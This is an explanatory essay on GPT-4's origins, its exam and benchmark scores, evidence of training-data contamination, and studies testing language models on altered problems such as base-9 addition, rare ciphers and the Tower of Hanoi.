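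The author thought that Altman's description favoured Hanson and matched the author's own impression of the field. As a small piece of evidence about who does the work, the review cites Google's 2023 paper on its language model PaLM 2, which credited 18 people for data, fewer for the architecture and more for the computing infrastructure. But the author thought Yudkowsky had the better case if "few insights" means that the finished system has a simple design. Needing few insights is a separate claim from having a simple design, since a few insights are enough to explain how to steer a rocket, but rockets are still very complicated.

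A reader replied that this was confused, because the key insight of the Transformer was extremely simple and the main difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was a lot more compute. The reader granted that OpenAI had done a great deal of engineering to make training work on more chips, but did not think the engineering itself made the model much better. The reader predicted that within two to three years a system with very simple source code and few clever hacks would match GPT-4's performance and compute efficiency, and that the best summary of how it differed from GPT-3 would be "0 to 2 concrete insights". The reader thought that this had already happened with GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that the first system to reach a new level tends to be full of hacks, because its builders lack polish or understanding or are working around bugs, and later builders gradually remove them.

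Someone had suggested to Altman that GPT-4 was the most complex software object humanity had yet produced. He thought this might be right, but expected it to be trivial in a couple of decades. The reader on LessWrong thought that would take only two or three years.

The forecast is compatible with most of what Altman said, because he was describing how OpenAI first reached GPT-4's level, while the reader was predicting what someone would need to do to reach it again. OpenAI could have made 300 changes of which only two turn out to be essential. Or the later system might look simple because its small improvements are outside its source code. Much of Altman's list concerned collecting and cleaning data, which leaves hardly any trace in the training program. A short program can also use standard software libraries that contain years of small improvements by other engineers. Simple code would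 therefore be good evidence about the design but weak evidence about how much work went into the result.

The reply doesn't support Yudkowsky's position much either. In the same review, the author had already credited Hanson with the better prediction about hardware. If compute explains most of the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the gap is somewhat weaker evidence for Hanson's view of insights but somewhat stronger evidence for his view of hardware.

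The reviewer replied that the reader had a point, and that Hanson and Yudkowsky were probably confused as well. The reviewer then listed four claims that the dispute might be about and guessed from memory where each man stood on them.

| Possible claim | Hanson | Yudkowsky | The author's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of making AI improve incrementally | For | Perhaps against | Ambiguous until someone defines "incremental" |
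| Many people, spread over space and time, make the improvements | For | Perhaps against | Hanson seems right |
| AI in its final form has an elegant architecture | More against | More for | Yudkowsky seems right, though "elegant" is vague |
| People know when they are making a significant improvement | Seems against | Seems for | Hard to call, but people often don't know |

Altman's statement bears mainly on the first claim, and only if one accepts his word for how small the wins were. It has little bearing on the second, because he was talking about a single company, and none on the third, because GPT-4 was not AI in its final form. The fourth claim is the most interesting for the question of causes, because if developers can't tell a deep insight from a clever hack when they make it, even an honest insider's count of small wins may be wrong. For example, the learning-rate schedule that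 Kaplan's team used looked like a technical detail until DeepMind found out how much it mattered.

Other commenters on the site disagreed even about what Altman had said. One cited him as saying that the returns from scaling compute were diminishing and that OpenAI would now put its main effort into better algorithms. Another thought he had meant scaling the number of parameters, not compute. That would make sense after Chinchilla, since developers could use extra compute to train on more text for some years without making their models much larger. The first commenter also expected progress to speed up sharply once AI could do much of the research, while the second expected models to become steadily more general as compute grew, as they had from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

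People could bet on the "0 to 2 insights" forecast in a prediction market titled "GPT-4 performance and compute efficiency from a simple architecture before 2026". Performance and efficiency are fairly easy to check. Another market, *Will there be an LLM as good as GPT*, was about models that match GPT-4 but take a fraction of the energy to train. A commenter argued for a yes because of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Its training took 2.788 million hours on chips that draw at most 0.35 kilowatts each, or just under a million kilowatt-hours. Even after the commenter doubled this to allow for other equipment, the total was far below the limit of five million.

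No calculation like that can decide whether an architecture is simple, so anyone who bet on the first market was betting partly on the judgment of the person who would resolve it. DeepSeek-V3 would be hard to judge. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* attributes its efficiency to three techniques, one more than the forecast allowed. But one of the three is a set of refinements to the mixture of experts, and the people on LessWrong had been unable to agree on whether that counts as a new insight.

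## GPT-4's exam and benchmark scores, and the questions it had seen in training

The test results that OpenAI published with GPT-4 were better evidence of its breadth of ability than a live demonstration, which contains only what the presenter picks. The results covered seven standard benchmarks and more than 30 exams and contests written for people. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on most of them, often by a lot. But many of the questions were public, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on an enormous amount of public text, so critics soon suspected that the training data included some of the answers.

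### The scores

The table gives the benchmark results in percent. The last column gives the best result from outside OpenAI's own tests. In several cases, that result came from a system built or trained for that one benchmark.

| Benchmark | Content | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Best outside system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Questions in 57 subjects | 70.0 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday events | 85.5 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
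| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | School science | 85.2 | 96.3 | 86.5 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 81.6 | 87.5 | 85.1 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 48.1 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 64.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |
| GSM-8K | School maths problems | 57.1 | 92.0 | 87.3 |

GPT-4 came first on every benchmark except DROP, where a network designed for numerical reasoning stayed ahead. That is impressive for a single model, although it won HumanEval by only two problems out of 164, against GPT-3.5 with an added method for testing its own programs. OpenAI also had MMLU machine-translated into other languages. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had in English. It did well in Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, among others, which a memory of the exact English wording could hardly explain.

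GPT-4 also scored much higher than GPT-3.5 on exams. On the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, GPT-4 got 298 points out of 400 and GPT-3.5 got 213. Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, are scored from 1 to 5. GPT-3.5 got a 1 in calculus and a 2 in macroeconomics, while GPT-4 got a 4 and a 5. In the semifinal of a biology olympiad, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 32nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 99th. On the theory test for advanced sommeliers, GPT-3.5 got 46 percent and GPT-4 got 77 percent.

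Other scores hardly changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models got a 2 in AP English Literature. Both also got 4 out of 6 for the essays in the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, even though GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile in its verbal section. On the AMC 10, a maths contest for younger high-school students, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. Thirty points means five right answers out of 25, the expected result of guessing among five options. GPT-4 doubled GPT-3.5's score on the AMC 12, the version for older students, but one lucky guess is worth six points, so neither change is very reliable.

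GPT-4 was also weak at Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests and gives participants ratings similar to those in chess. OpenAI simulated ten recent contests, allowing ten attempts at each problem, and GPT-4's average rating was 392, in the bottom 5 percent. In about half of the simulations it solved nothing and got a rating of zero, while in its best contest it got about 1,300.

A student with a 4 in AP Calculus would normally do better than chance on the AMC 10. AP Calculus follows a published syllabus and mostly uses standard kinds of problem, whereas the AMC needs little advanced maths but requires students to find their own approach. GPT-4's scores therefore suggest that it had learned many techniques for familiar kinds of question. English Literature fits this explanation less well, because GPT-4 did badly even though old exam questions and model essays are easy to find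 online.

### What human feedback added

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 averaged 73.7 percent on the multiple-choice questions before the human-feedback stage and 74.0 percent after it. Scores on individual exams changed a good deal in both directions. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3 to 71.7 percent and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0 to 76.7, though the microeconomics section had only 30 questions, so some of the change is probably chance. OpenAI left essays out of the comparison because a model trained to follow instructions would have had an advantage in writing them.

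Human feedback therefore can't be the single trick behind the multiple-choice results. That leaves pretraining, which includes the compute and nearly everything on Altman's list, and the comparison doesn't show which of these were responsible. Feedback did help on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, where GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before the feedback stage and much better after it.

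### OpenAI's search for seen questions

Contamination means that test questions, or close variants of them, appear in the training data. To check for it, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from every exam question, picked three random 50-character stretches from each and searched the pretraining data for them. It counted a question as seen if any of the three appeared. It then recalculated the exam score without the seen questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

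On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, the search flagged 39 of 100 questions. GPT-4 got 64 percent of these right and 84 percent of the rest, so leaving out the flagged questions would have raised its score from 163 to 169. GPT-4 also did worse on the flagged questions in the maths section of the GRE, but it did better on those in the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, getting 76 percent of them right and 60 percent of the rest. Since removing flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them, OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the results overall.

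The LSAT result is somewhat reassuring but hard to interpret. GPT-4 did worse on the flagged questions, and since having seen a question should not make it harder, those questions were presumably more difficult to begin with. Exposure could therefore have helped GPT-4 with them without the comparison showing it. The search also ignored the answers, so a match may mean only that GPT-4 had read the passage a question was about. The search flagged 92 percent of the AP English Literature exam, which quotes published poems and novels, and GPT-4 still scored only 2 out of 5.

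OpenAI deliberately mixed practice problems from the training sets of GSM-8K, a school maths benchmark, and MATH, a harder one, into GPT-4's pretraining data. It used only part of each training set, and these problems were separate from the test questions. OpenAI advised readers to treat GPT-4's 92.0 percent on GSM-8K as something between a score on an unfamiliar task and the score of a model tuned for the benchmark. It also listed chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, for GPT-4's score but not for GPT-3.5's 57.1 percent. The improvement is therefore poor evidence of how much general mathematical skill GPT-4 had gained.

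Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, compared four ways of matching text on 13 benchmarks, using seven Llama and Pythia models whose training data they could search. They estimated the effect of contamination as the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the unflagged questions. For the largest Llama model, the best method gave an effect of 18 points on HumanEval. OpenAI's search flagged a quarter of HumanEval, and the same calculation gives an effect of 1.4 points for GPT-4. Singh and colleagues concluded that developers had probably understated the problem because their searches missed too much, and that larger models tend to gain more from contamination. But they did not test GPT-4, and their method has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because the unflagged questions may be harder.

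### Programming problems before and after September 2021

Contest problems allow a cleaner test because each has a publication date, and almost all of GPT-4's training data dates from September 2021 or earlier. Shortly after GPT-4's release, the programmer Horace He reported that it had solved ten out of ten easy Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor followed this up in AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* by testing it on easy problems from different parts of 2021. It regularly solved those from before September 5 but none from after September 12. When they gave it only a problem's title, it produced a link to the problem's contest, with the round number off by one. It had no internet access, so it must have remembered the link.

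These were small samples, but Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the test on nearly 5,000 Codeforces problems in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*. They had GPT-4 write one program for each problem and submitted it to the site for judging. GPT-4 solved 81.4 percent of the easy problems published up to September 2021 and 11.7 percent of the later ones. Its success rate fell from 43.7 percent to zero on medium problems and from 11.4 percent to zero on hard ones. With five attempts per problem, it still solved only 20 percent of the newer easy ones. Most of its failures came on the first test case, which is usually the example printed in the problem, so it had often misunderstood the problem.

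*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found similar evidence. The link between GPT-4's success on a Codeforces problem and the problem's presence on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, changed significantly at the training cutoff. On Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-3.5 solved any problem published after the cutoff.

Most of GPT-4's success on the older problems almost certainly depended on having seen them or their solutions. The newer problems could instead have been harder in some way that their difficulty ratings missed. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) found that the rating of o4-mini-high, a much stronger OpenAI model, fell from above 2,300 to around 1,900 on the most recent contests, perhaps partly because the style of the contests had changed. But contest styles change gradually, and it would be a strange coincidence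 if they had changed this much just as GPT-4's training data ended.

These results don't show that OpenAI inflated GPT-4's Codeforces score. As AI Snake Oil acknowledged, OpenAI had used recent contests, and the rating of 392 was accordingly very low. GPT-4 also solved some problems it could not have seen, so it was not only repeating solutions from its training data. But the results still weaken the claim that it had a general programming skill, because a person who could solve four-fifths of the easy problems from 2020 would not fail nearly all of those from 2022.

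### The bar exam percentile

The bar exam is stronger evidence of GPT-4's ability. AI Snake Oil said it was the one exam for which OpenAI had probably used fresh questions. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) used essay questions from July 2022, after GPT-4's training data ended. The multiple-choice questions came from an official practice exam that is available only for purchase, and OpenAI's search found none of them in the training data. GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2 percent for an early version of ChatGPT and 68 percent for the average student. Its total score, including the essays, was about 297, and most states that use the exam require 270 or less.

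Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected mainly to the claim that GPT-4's score put it in the top tenth of test takers. The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles. The figure seems to have come from a chart for the February exam in Illinois, and most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. On the July chart, GPT-4 was at about the 68th percentile.

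To compare GPT-4 with people taking the exam for the first time, Martínez assumed that their scores follow a bell curve. First-timers score 287.6 on average, with a standard deviation of roughly 35 points, estimated from New York's pass rate. GPT-4's score is therefore only about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile. If 270 is taken as the pass mark, about 31 percent of first-timers fail, and GPT-4 is ahead of (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45 percent, of those who pass. (The paper's abstract gives 48 percent.) On the essays alone, it is ahead of only about 15 percent of those who pass.

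Even that may be too high. Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score almost exactly, but pointed out that researchers from the original study had graded the essays themselves, without an official marking guide or any reported training as bar examiners. They compared GPT-4's essays with good answers published by the state of Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. But they also had independent lawyers grade some essays blind, and those lawyers gave the same or higher marks.

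Katz and Bommarito told Reuters (*Stellar or so-so?*, 2023) that they stood by the 90th percentile. They considered it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared it with people who took the exam before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. Neither point answers the objection to using the February chart, so Martínez's estimates seem closer to the truth. But Martínez agreed that GPT-4 very probably passed, and his method also lowers GPT-3.5's percentile, to about the 2nd among first-time takers. The improvement between the models is therefore still large, at about 60 percentile points compared with 80 in OpenAI's figures.

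GPT-4 therefore did well on legal questions that it had probably never seen. Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI found that it also did well on medical licensing questions behind a paywall, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted in AI Snake Oil that this made memorisation less likely. They still objected that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work. A model that has read thousands of old questions may need only shallow reasoning to answer a new one.

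### Soft contamination

Three years later, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on a model whose training data they could read. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they looked for "semantic duplicates", training texts that differ from a test question in wording but have the same content, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Training on such texts is called soft contamination. For example, a puzzle about sorting parcels by weight might duplicate one about ranking runners by speed.

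They searched 1 percent of the pretraining text and all of the post-training text of Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended this kind of method to OpenAI in 2023. For each test question, the researchers had another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether the closest texts were real duplicates. They checked its judgments against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand and found that it missed more duplicates than it wrongly reported.

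Spiesberger and colleagues found that at least 76 percent of the problems in a Codeforces test set had a semantic duplicate in the data they searched, as did every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python tasks. OpenAI's 50-character search would have removed only 6.5 percent of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.3 percent of the MBPP duplicates. All the methods they tried, combined, removed 10.9 percent for Codeforces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

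To measure the effect on scores, they split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half and tested it on the original questions from both. On MuSR, which has multi-step questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on both halves. Training on texts that were only similar to the questions made almost no difference. The gain did not carry over to another benchmark of detective stories, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance there, so this is weak evidence that it had learned nothing more general.

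This is a serious problem for OpenAI's contamination check. The duplicates had raised scores on both halves of MuSR by about 20 points, so someone who compared the halves after training would find no difference and might conclude that contamination didn't matter. Similarly, GPT-4's higher score on the unseen LSAT questions does not show how well it would have done without any LSAT questions in its training data.

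Spiesberger and colleagues then tested a more realistic number of duplicates. For MBPP, 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of training texts were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts for each question. To match that rate, they trained three small models on 10,000 ordinary examples mixed with four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR questions. Accuracy on the other half of MuSR ended 10 to 11 points higher than after training without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The duplicates also made up a fairly large share of the examples, 5 percent, and training at this late stage may not have the same effect as pretraining.

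The effect varied between benchmarks too. Reworded logic puzzles from ZebraLogic hardly helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy. Duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on the unseen half by 7 points. They also raised the score on HumanEval, a different benchmark, from 55.3 to 67.0 percent, so the model had learned something that worked on Python problems more widely.

It is debatable whether all of this should count as contamination. A student who practises on old exam papers and then solves new questions of the same kind has learned something real. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, which is why they call the result shallow generalization rather than memorisation. They also warn against using their paper to dismiss the abilities of language models. They describe something close to a stock of narrow techniques, each of which works on one family of questions.

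Nobody outside OpenAI can search GPT-4's training data, so we cannot say how much of its 86.4 percent on MMLU came about this way. Exposure alone probably doesn't explain its lead over GPT-3.5, which had also learned from a great deal of public text, although a larger model may have learned more from the same duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues also raise the objection to their own project that developers may not need models with general skill if the training data covers every common task. GPT-4's Codeforces results show the limits of that approach, since programming contests were common in its training data and it still failed on most of the new problems.

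## Altered problems, 2023 to 2026: does the ability survive a change in the question?

GPT-4 passed a bar exam with fresh questions but failed nearly all new programming problems, so its scores don't show how far its skills extended beyond the kinds of question it was trained on. Researchers can test this more directly by changing a rule or detail in a familiar problem so that the usual answer is wrong but the reasoning required is the same. A model should do about as well on the altered version if it has learned the method, and much worse if it has mostly learned the usual version.

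### Addition in base 9

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on eleven tasks and altered versions of them. The simplest task is adding two-digit numbers, in base 10 or in another base. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, whereas ordinary addition would give 62. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so one writes 3 and carries 1, and then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. The steps are the same as in ordinary addition, except that one carries at nine instead of ten.

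When told to think step by step, GPT-4 solved 98.2 percent of 1,000 problems in base 10 and 38.6 percent of 1,000 problems in base 9. Wu and colleagues checked that it understood the instruction by asking which number comes after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 got 90 percent of these right, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop. It did better in base 16 (74.0 percent) and base 8 (60.2 percent) than in base 11 (56.5 percent) or base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to 10, but programmers often use 8 and 16, so the pattern suggests that familiarity mattered more than difficulty.

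The table gives GPT-4's scores in percent on seven of the tasks, with the same instruction to think step by step.

| Task | Alteration | Usual version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 |
| Predicting what a Python program prints | Lists count from 1, not 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 |
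| Placing three objects by compass direction | Compass turned by 180 degrees | 98.0 | 9.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET | One rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 |
| Naming a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3 | 44.9 |

On the altered chess problems, GPT-4 scored 53.6 percent, which is not clearly better than guessing, because half of the openings were legal and a coin toss would get 50 percent. In base-9 addition it scored 38.6 percent. Guessing would get almost nothing right there, so that score shows real but unreliable skill.

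With 16 worked additions in the prompt, GPT-4's score on base-9 addition rose sharply, to 88.4 percent. This improvement is at least as informative as the remaining gap, which Wu and colleagues emphasise. Sixteen examples could hardly have taught a model place-value arithmetic from nothing, so GPT-4 probably already had most of what it needed but often failed to apply it.

The gap widened with longer numbers. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4 still got 83.4 percent right in base 10 but only 14.6 percent in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slow decline in base 10 to memorisation. But memorised answers can't fully explain it, just as they couldn't fully explain GPT-3's three-digit sums. GPT-4 had a method that worked on unfamiliar numbers, so it could do much more than recall memorised sums. However, the method depended so heavily on base 10 that it fell far short of an understanding of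 addition.

### Rare ciphers, long multiplications and strange alphabets

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that, because GPT-4 was trained to predict internet text, it should do better on tasks that are common online. They also expected it to do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where that likelihood should be irrelevant.

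One test used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. People on internet forums hide spoilers with a shift of 13, which is about 60 times as common online as a shift of 2. The two are equally easy to decode by counting, but GPT-4 did much better with the shift of 13. Given a message with a shift of 12 that decodes to "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

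The content of the message mattered too. McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones, and then shuffled the words to get a third set. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones. They explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the cipher text, and the second measures how likely the answer is as ordinary English. If a model had learned the cipher perfectly, only one answer would fit and the second factor would make no difference. GPT-4 had learned it imperfectly, so several answers were plausible and it tended to give the more fluent one. A wrong answer, such as the sentence about the apocalypse, can therefore be good English.

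GPT-4 also did better with familiar formulas. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on longer problems rather than unfamiliar ones. GPT-4 got 59 percent of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew. To find out whether more training would help, they trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps gave the same result.

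The models' wrong answers often began and ended with the correct digits. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and the first digit can often be estimated from their first digits. A model can learn these shortcuts without learning to multiply. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models solve such problems by matching pieces of the calculation to pieces from their training data. This conclusion is well supported for GPT-3, because they controlled its extra training, but less certain for GPT-4, which they could only test with prompts.

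Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to school maths. They turned 100 problems from the GSM-8K benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on these than on the originals, though the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, hardly changed. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores much more, by as much as 65 points. In a problem about kiwis picked over three days, the text mentions that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five. This looks like a habit from school problems, where nearly every number is meant to be used, though a careful student might also wonder why the question mentioned the small kiwis.

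None of these studies shows how well people cope with the same alterations, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) compares people with language models on altered problems. It responds to *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022), which found that GPT-3 matched or beat university students at several kinds of analogy. In one kind, "a b c" changes to "a b d", and the task is to change "i j k" in the same way. Lewis and Mitchell reordered the alphabet or replaced it with symbols. If the alphabet begins m, d, r, t, a, then "m d r" changes to "m d t", and "d r t" should change to "d r a".

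On the simpler problems, people did nearly as well with the strange alphabets, while the GPT models, including GPT-4, did far worse. On harder ones, both did poorly even with the normal alphabet. In puzzles with grids of digits, only one of two alterations hurt the models more than it hurt people. In analogies between stories, the order of the possible answers affected the models' choices but not people's.

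### Could GPT-4 reason at all?

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (August 2023), the computer scientist Konstantine Arkoudas concluded from failures like these that the model was "utterly incapable of reasoning", despite "occasional flashes of analytical brilliance". He gave it 21 problems of many kinds and examined its explanations as well as its answers. In one problem, a woman has a normal heart rate at 9 a.m. and normal blood pressure at 7 p.m., and dies at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 replied that this could not be determined.

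Reading GPT-4's explanations is a good method because a wrong step can reveal a gap that a score of 80 percent would hide. The Mable problem requires no long calculation or unusual rule, so neither can explain the failure. Arkoudas acknowledged that the improvement over GPT-3.5 was impressive. He also considered the objection that a kind of problem can be extremely hard in the worst case but still manageable in practice, and he granted that human reasoning is fluid and messy.

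But his conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Twenty-one failures on problems he chose show that GPT-4 was unreliable, but they don't show that it couldn't reason. A model that could not reason at all would not solve 61 of 100 SET puzzles with an inverted rule or more than a third of base-9 additions. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for such models, not that the models can't do them. Wu and colleagues wrote that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, which fits their results better than the view that a model does only one or the other.

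They also guessed that people working in base 9 would make more mistakes if rushed but could manage with enough time, though they did not test this. Lewis and Mitchell's comparison is better evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiarity more than people do. But they used simple prompts that did not ask for intermediate steps, while the human participants could work through a problem in their heads. The comparison therefore shows how GPT-4 did when it answered at once, and is weaker evidence of what it could have done if asked to work step by step.

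### Tower of Hanoi and *The Illusion of Thinking*

By 2025 developers had reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In June, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that these models still lacked general problem-solving skill. They tested the models on four puzzles that could be enlarged without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

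Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves, but almost always failed with eight, which take 255. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini also failed beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better when the prompt contained a complete procedure for solving the puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues found this especially surprising, because following a procedure should be easier than discovering one.

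However, small errors can add up to a sharp collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 percent of the time and never corrects a mistake. It will solve the five-disk puzzle in 73 percent of attempts, seven disks in 28 percent, eight in 8 percent and nine in less than 1 percent. The score plunges even though the model is equally good at every move. This would also explain why the procedure didn't help, since the model's problem would be carrying out the steps, not knowing them. Accumulated errors are probably not the full explanation, though. Claude's near-perfect score with five disks implies an error rate below 1 percent in short puzzles, and Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with twelve disks than with ten.

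*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, appeared within days in reply. It argued that the models had stopped because the answers were too long to write out. One model had written that the pattern continues but that it would stop there to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, rather than list all 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded, though there were only a few trials.

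The argument about length does not explain the Hanoi results well. Lawsen estimated that the models had room to write out solutions for 12 or 13 disks, well past the point where they failed. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues noted that the first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came after only about 40 moves. The programs are also weak evidence of reasoning, because the solution is a standard exercise in programming textbooks. But they support Lawsen's broader point that the puzzle is easy to understand and tedious to carry out, so we can infer little from a failure at move 40 about whether a model understands it.

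The comment was clearly right about another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. The Apple team had tested six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, which is impossible to solve, and had counted every attempt as a failure. They later removed these cases, but noted that the models mostly failed even with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 moves, too few for slips over a long sequence to explain the failures. The team suggested that examples of the puzzle might be scarce online, which would mean the models failed because it was unfamiliar.

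In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, so the earlier failure at that size was a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general. It also solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which are easier than they sound because two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this never separates an actor from their agent. Gemini struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allows far fewer safe moves.

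On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. They took this as evidence that Gemini was limited partly by its reasoning and not only by the length of the answer. But the total number of moves stayed the same, so mistakes could still accumulate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) described a system that gave each move to a model as a separate task and chose the move by a vote among repeated answers. It solved 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The whole system achieved this, and a model working alone would have made a mistake somewhere. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a failure at eight disks as proof that language models can't follow the procedure.

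### Newer models on altered problems

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest before-and-after comparison. The team gave some of its 2023 tests to an early version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On five tasks, including ciphers, acronyms and sorting, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions. For example, it made acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent. Earlier models had shown large gaps on at least some of these tasks.

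The tests may have become too easy to show a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of them harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It also did worse with the rare cipher when the message was unlikely. Its accuracy on cipher messages ranged from 92 percent for the most likely to 47 percent for the least likely. Even where its accuracy was equal, o1 wrote a much longer chain of thought for the rare cipher and the rare acronyms. People also tend to slow down on unfamiliar versions of a task and still get them right, so a longer chain of thought alone is not a sign of narrow ability.

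Models without this training still did poorly. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o got at most 36 percent of messages with a shift of 12 exactly right, and at most 20 percent when the text was random. The other models tested averaged zero.

Multiplication has improved both with and without written steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that most current models solve more than 90 percent of three-digit multiplications without writing down any steps, but still cannot multiply five-digit numbers that way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that the leading models in its tests stayed above 50 percent accuracy up to eight digits, while every model failed at fifteen. Long multiplication takes 64 one-digit products for two eight-digit numbers and 225 for two fifteen-digit numbers.

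*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that the product of the total digit count and the non-zero digit count predicts accuracy well. This product roughly measures how much work the multiplication takes. The remaining errors therefore look more like slips in a long calculation than ignorance of the method. A person working without paper would also fail long before fifteen digits.

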